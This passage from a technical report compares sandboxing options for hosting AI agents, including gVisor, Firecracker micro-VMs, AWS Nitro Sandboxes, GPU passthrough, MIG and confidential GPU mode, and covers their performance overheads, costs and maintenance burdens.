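| Google's fixed overhead | 5.1 GiB | 10 virtual CPUs |
| Microsoft's default machine | 80 GB | 40 cores |

An operator who plans with the first figure will run out of memory quickly. With Google's overhead, processor time may run out before memory does. A server with 64 virtual CPUs would set aside nearly a sixth of them for these 40 micro-VMs.

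gVisor's memory overhead is small and mostly fixed, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* notes that ordinary calculations run at full speed because the CPU executes them directly. System calls are slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured gVisor in a healthcare company's agent system, where it added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. Neither mattered much there, because each request to a language model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. An agent that compiles software or installs thousands of small files would notice the difference more. Google Cloud warns that work with many small system calls may need more powerful machines, or more of them.

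*Goldilocks Isolation* found that Firecracker and gVisor copied memory noticeably more slowly than the other sandboxes it tested. But micro-VMs such as Firecracker can also make performance steadier. In *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), one program repeatedly requested memory while up to seven neighbours did the same. The program slowed down under gVisor and in ordinary processes because it and its neighbours competed for the same locks in the host's kernel. Under Firecracker, it was slow just after starting and then stayed steady, because the guest's kernel reused memory it already had.

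### Nitro Sandboxes

AWS customers who wanted to run their own micro-VMs previously had two main choices. They could rent a whole physical server, as AWS's *Enhancing Kubernetes workload isolation and security using Kata Containers* recommends, or run micro-VMs inside a rented virtual machine, as Browser Use does. The second method, nested virtualisation, slows memory access and VM exits because both involve two hypervisors.

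Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS launched in November 2026, avoids nesting virtual machines. A customer's rented machine supplies the processor time and memory, and AWS's hypervisor runs each sandbox as a separate virtual machine beside it. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports AWS's claim that compute and memory speed are "near-native".

AWS does not charge extra for the sandboxes, but InfoQ lists three limits from AWS's documentation: no GPU passthrough, at most five sandboxes per virtual CPU, and half the compute on machines that use SMT (two threads per core). The last limit probably comes from leaving one thread per core idle so that sandboxes do not share a core.

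Suppose a customer rents a machine with 64 virtual CPUs, two threads on each of 32 cores, that can hold at most 320 sandboxes. If the sandboxes can use only one thread per core, the customer pays for 64 virtual CPUs but gets 32. Google Cloud likewise charges for every virtual CPU whether SMT is on or off. Work that filled one machine may then need up to two, though the loss is usually smaller because a thread runs faster when it has a core to itself. The customer can also choose an Arm machine with one thread per core.

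The limit of five per virtual CPU matters most for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model's output. If each agent uses the processor 2% of the time, 50 could in principle share a virtual CPU, but Nitro Sandboxes allows only five. The customer therefore has to rent ten times as many virtual CPUs, unless memory would have run out before 50 agents could share one.

### GPU passthrough and gVisor

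Once a GPU has its instructions and data, it calculates at about the same speed in a virtual machine as on bare metal (a server without virtualisation). The slowdown is in the work done by the CPU. Bitchebe and Balmau (2025), in *MaLV-OS*, trained three kinds of model on a server with eight V100 GPUs, both on bare metal and in a KVM virtual machine with passthrough. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine. The largest increase was 37%, for a model that finds kidney tumours in medical scans, trained on all eight GPUs.

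That model needs a lot of preparation on the CPU, which extra GPUs do not speed up. Suppose preparation takes 10 minutes, and the GPU work takes 80 minutes on one GPU or 10 minutes on eight. If virtualisation slows only the preparation, by 30%, the total rises by 3% on one GPU, from 90 to 93 minutes, and by 15% on eight, from 20 to 23 minutes.

Careful configuration can remove most of the loss. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that virtual machines with eight A100 GPUs came close to bare-metal speed in every test. IBM's engineers had to change BIOS settings for the IOMMU and PCIe, pass network functions through to the guest, and use large memory pages, which reduce the work of translating addresses. The two teams used different hardware and workloads, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

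gVisor's developers claim a negligible slowdown for tasks that mainly use the GPU, because their software only forwards the program's occasional calls to the driver. MIG also adds no software step to each calculation. Its main cost is that a program with one-seventh of the compute units cannot use the other six-sevenths, even when they are idle.

### Why confidential mode slows some tasks more than others

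Because confidential mode encrypts traffic to the GPU but not the GPU's own memory, it hardly affects arithmetic on the chip. The clearest measurements come from Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, they ran the same work with and without confidential mode on one server with B200 GPUs in 2026:

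| Task | GPUs | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with Qwen3-8B on unmodified software | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Answering with Qwen2.5-72B on patched software | 1 | About 1% or less in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Answering with MiniMax-M2.7 on patched software | 4 | 1.5% |
| Answering with MiniMax-M2.7 on patched software | 8 | About 3% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% longer per step |
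| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% longer per step |

Confidential mode adds a fixed delay to each command, so it slows small requests proportionally more than large ones. Submitting a command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A server may submit about 185 commands in each step that produces the next token for each of its users, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, this lengthened a step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. The same delay would add only 11% to a step that takes 20 milliseconds with a larger batch.

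Two software changes remove most of this slowdown. The first is to use a CUDA graph, which records a series of commands so that the CPU can submit them all at once. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The second is to have a background worker handle the transfer of finished tokens from the GPU to the CPU. The GPU normally starts its next step during this transfer, but confidential mode makes the server wait for the transfer to finish, leaving the GPU idle. The background worker lets the two overlap again. Operators should therefore check their serving software before blaming the hardware for a large slowdown.

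Independent tests on older GPUs fit this explanation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a loss of less than 10% on an H100 rented from Microsoft Azure, and the loss shrank as requests and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200.

Confidential mode also slows large transfers. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB per second from the CPU to the GPU in ordinary mode and 3.5 in confidential mode, though confidential mode reached about 10 in another of their tests. At those confidential-mode speeds, loading tenant B's 140 GB of weights would take 40 or 14 seconds instead of 2.7. This is acceptable if B loads the model once a day, but not if the server keeps switching models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested such switching on one H100 and found that ordinary mode processed 45 to 70% more requests than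 confidential mode.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encryption also slows the traffic between them. The GPUs exchange most of their data while they read the prompt, so the delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, encryption reduced speed by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and by 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Four GPUs ran this model at 94% of the speed of eight, so an operator could halve both the encryption overhead and the number of GPUs. Training needs a large exchange of data at every step, so its slowdown is harder to avoid.

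Training across several servers would probably slow down more. On the B200 system, confidential mode blocked direct transfers between GPUs and network cards, so data had to pass through the CPU at both ends. In the earlier example, Tenant A's exchange of 3.5 GB between two servers took 0.07 seconds. At 10 GB per second through the CPU, it would take at least 0.35 seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this case. Newer hardware should let GPUs and network cards exchange protected data directly.

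### Seven small tasks on seven GPUs

Suppose seven tenants each have a task that needs a seventh of a GPU. If each tenant gets a whole GPU, the operator needs seven GPUs and each is 86% idle. With MIG, all seven tasks fit on one GPU.

Bitchebe and Balmau quote AWS prices of $32.77 to $40.96 per hour for a machine with eight A100s. The lower price works out at about $4.10 per GPU:

| Arrangement | GPUs | Total per hour | Cost per task per hour |
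|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant per GPU | 7 | $28.70 | $4.10 |
| MIG, if each task fits in 10 GB | 1 | $4.10 | $0.59 |
| MIG, if each task needs 14 GB | 2 | $8.20 | $1.17 |

The third row assumes 80 GB GPUs, each divided into four 20 GB parts. Even then, MIG costs less than a third as much as separate GPUs. The six extra GPUs in the first row would cost about $215,000 a year.

Giving each tenant its own GPU requires seven times as many GPUs when the tasks are this small, which is far more than any of the slowdowns above would require. If confidential mode made a GPU 39% slower, for example, the operator would need 1.64 GPUs to do the work of one. When each tenant can fill a whole GPU, as tenants A and B do, separating them requires no extra GPUs.

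### How prices favour weaker boundaries

An operator who gives every small task its own GPU has to charge about seven times as much as a competitor who uses MIG. Competition pushes operators towards sharing GPUs, because customers can easily compare prices but few can test whether their neighbours can measure their activity through a shared cache.

The cheapest ways to share a GPU also provide the weakest isolation. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) notes that only high-end data-centre GPUs offer MIG, so operators with other cards use software to share them. Google Cloud advises customers not to use time-sharing with its GPU sandboxes because time-sharing does not fully isolate the sandboxes from each other. Neither Google's micro-VMs nor Nitro Sandboxes support GPUs, so customers of either service have to move GPU work to a different kind of sandbox or machine.

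Serving many users from one model is cheaper still. InfoQ reports that AWS's Lambda GPU service costs 9.75% more than the machine it runs on and lets up to 48 calls share one model. If a machine with one GPU cost $1 an hour, each of 48 simultaneous users would cost about 2 cents an hour. Giving each user a separate machine would multiply the bill by 48, which few businesses could justify for ordinary chat.

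Operators can save much of this money without putting different tenants on the same GPU. If the seven tasks belonged to two tenants, they could run on two GPUs, with MIG dividing each GPU among one tenant's tasks. An operator can also run an agent's code separately from the model it uses. Tenant D's code could run in a CPU micro-VM and send prompts to a model server over the network. D would no longer need part of GPU 7, but would have to trust the model server with its prompts.

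### Matching versions and hardware layouts

With stronger isolation, engineers also have to test more combinations of software. With passthrough, the guest's driver has to work with both the guest's kernel and the GPU's firmware. gVisor has to recognise each driver version's commands, so Google Cloud's gVisor sandboxes support only the latest and default NVIDIA drivers for each version of its Kubernetes service. The sandboxes also do not support RDMA, which large training jobs rely on.

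Small dependencies can also add upkeep. Ray's sandboxes need a recent version of a file-system tool, and the version in Ray's own Ubuntu 22.04 images is too old. Operators have to build the tool from source and retest it when they upgrade.

Copying the host's PCIe layout into a guest with several GPUs adds work too. If the copy is missing or wrong, the guest's software could pair a GPU with a distant network card, which would slow training without an error message. According to Superuser, Kata also offers a simpler layout for tasks that do not need fast routes between devices. Engineers have to choose a layout for each kind of task and measure the result.

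### Saving, moving and monitoring a GPU task

Micro-VM snapshots normally leave out the contents of a physical GPU, but other software can partly make up for this. The vendor Cedana does so by intercepting a program's GPU calls, and its *GPU Interposing and Performance* reports an overhead of about 3% in tests of raw GPU speed. Cerebrium's *Reducing GPU Cold Starts with Memory Snapshots*, from July 2026, advertises a service that restores GPU programs in seconds. These tools make restarts faster, but they add another component that must stay compatible with NVIDIA's software as it changes.

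The same difficulty affects live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another host with only a brief pause. With passthrough, the GPU's state has to move too, and the new host needs a compatible GPU. If either is impossible, the operator has to stop the task and restart it elsewhere. If tenant A's eight-GPU job saves its progress every 30 minutes, an unplanned stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, which is two GPU-hours, or about $8 at the earlier price, plus the time to restart. A planned stop just after a save loses almost no work.

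Isolation makes monitoring harder because the operator can see less from outside the guest. Google Cloud warns that tools that trace network connections can access only a micro-VM's network interfaces. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables some precise timers and detailed profiling of GPU programs because both could leak data. Developers have to find slow code from the CPU side.

Operators can still collect coarse measurements. AWS, for example, now reports figures for each GPU once a minute without installing software in the customer's machine. Such measurements can reveal an idle or failing GPU, but probably not a short attack or a covert channel.

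### Patching forty kernels

A host with 40 ordinary containers has one Linux kernel to patch, while a host with 40 micro-VMs has 41. The operator can build one new kernel image for all the guests, but each running guest keeps its old kernel until it restarts. The operator must also rebuild every snapshot that includes the old kernel, or new sessions started from those snapshots will still run it. If sessions last at most eight hours, as on Lambda MicroVMs, no guest will be running the old kernel eight hours after the operator replaces the snapshots.

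Micro-VMs make the restarts needed for kernel updates less disruptive. To replace the kernel that 40 containers share, the operator usually has to restart the host and interrupt every task. The operator can restart micro-VMs one at a time, although a flaw in the host's own kernel still affects them all.

The surrounding service needs maintenance too. Before Browser Use moved to Firecracker, it ran its browsers on Unikraft, and an engineer had to add capacity by hand when demand rose. Mato recounts that one load test took the service down for 45 minutes. AWS sells Lambda MicroVMs partly as a way to avoid developing the expertise to run such a service. Buying them makes sense for a small company whose agents only need CPUs, but operators who want micro-VMs with GPUs still have to do much of the work themselves.
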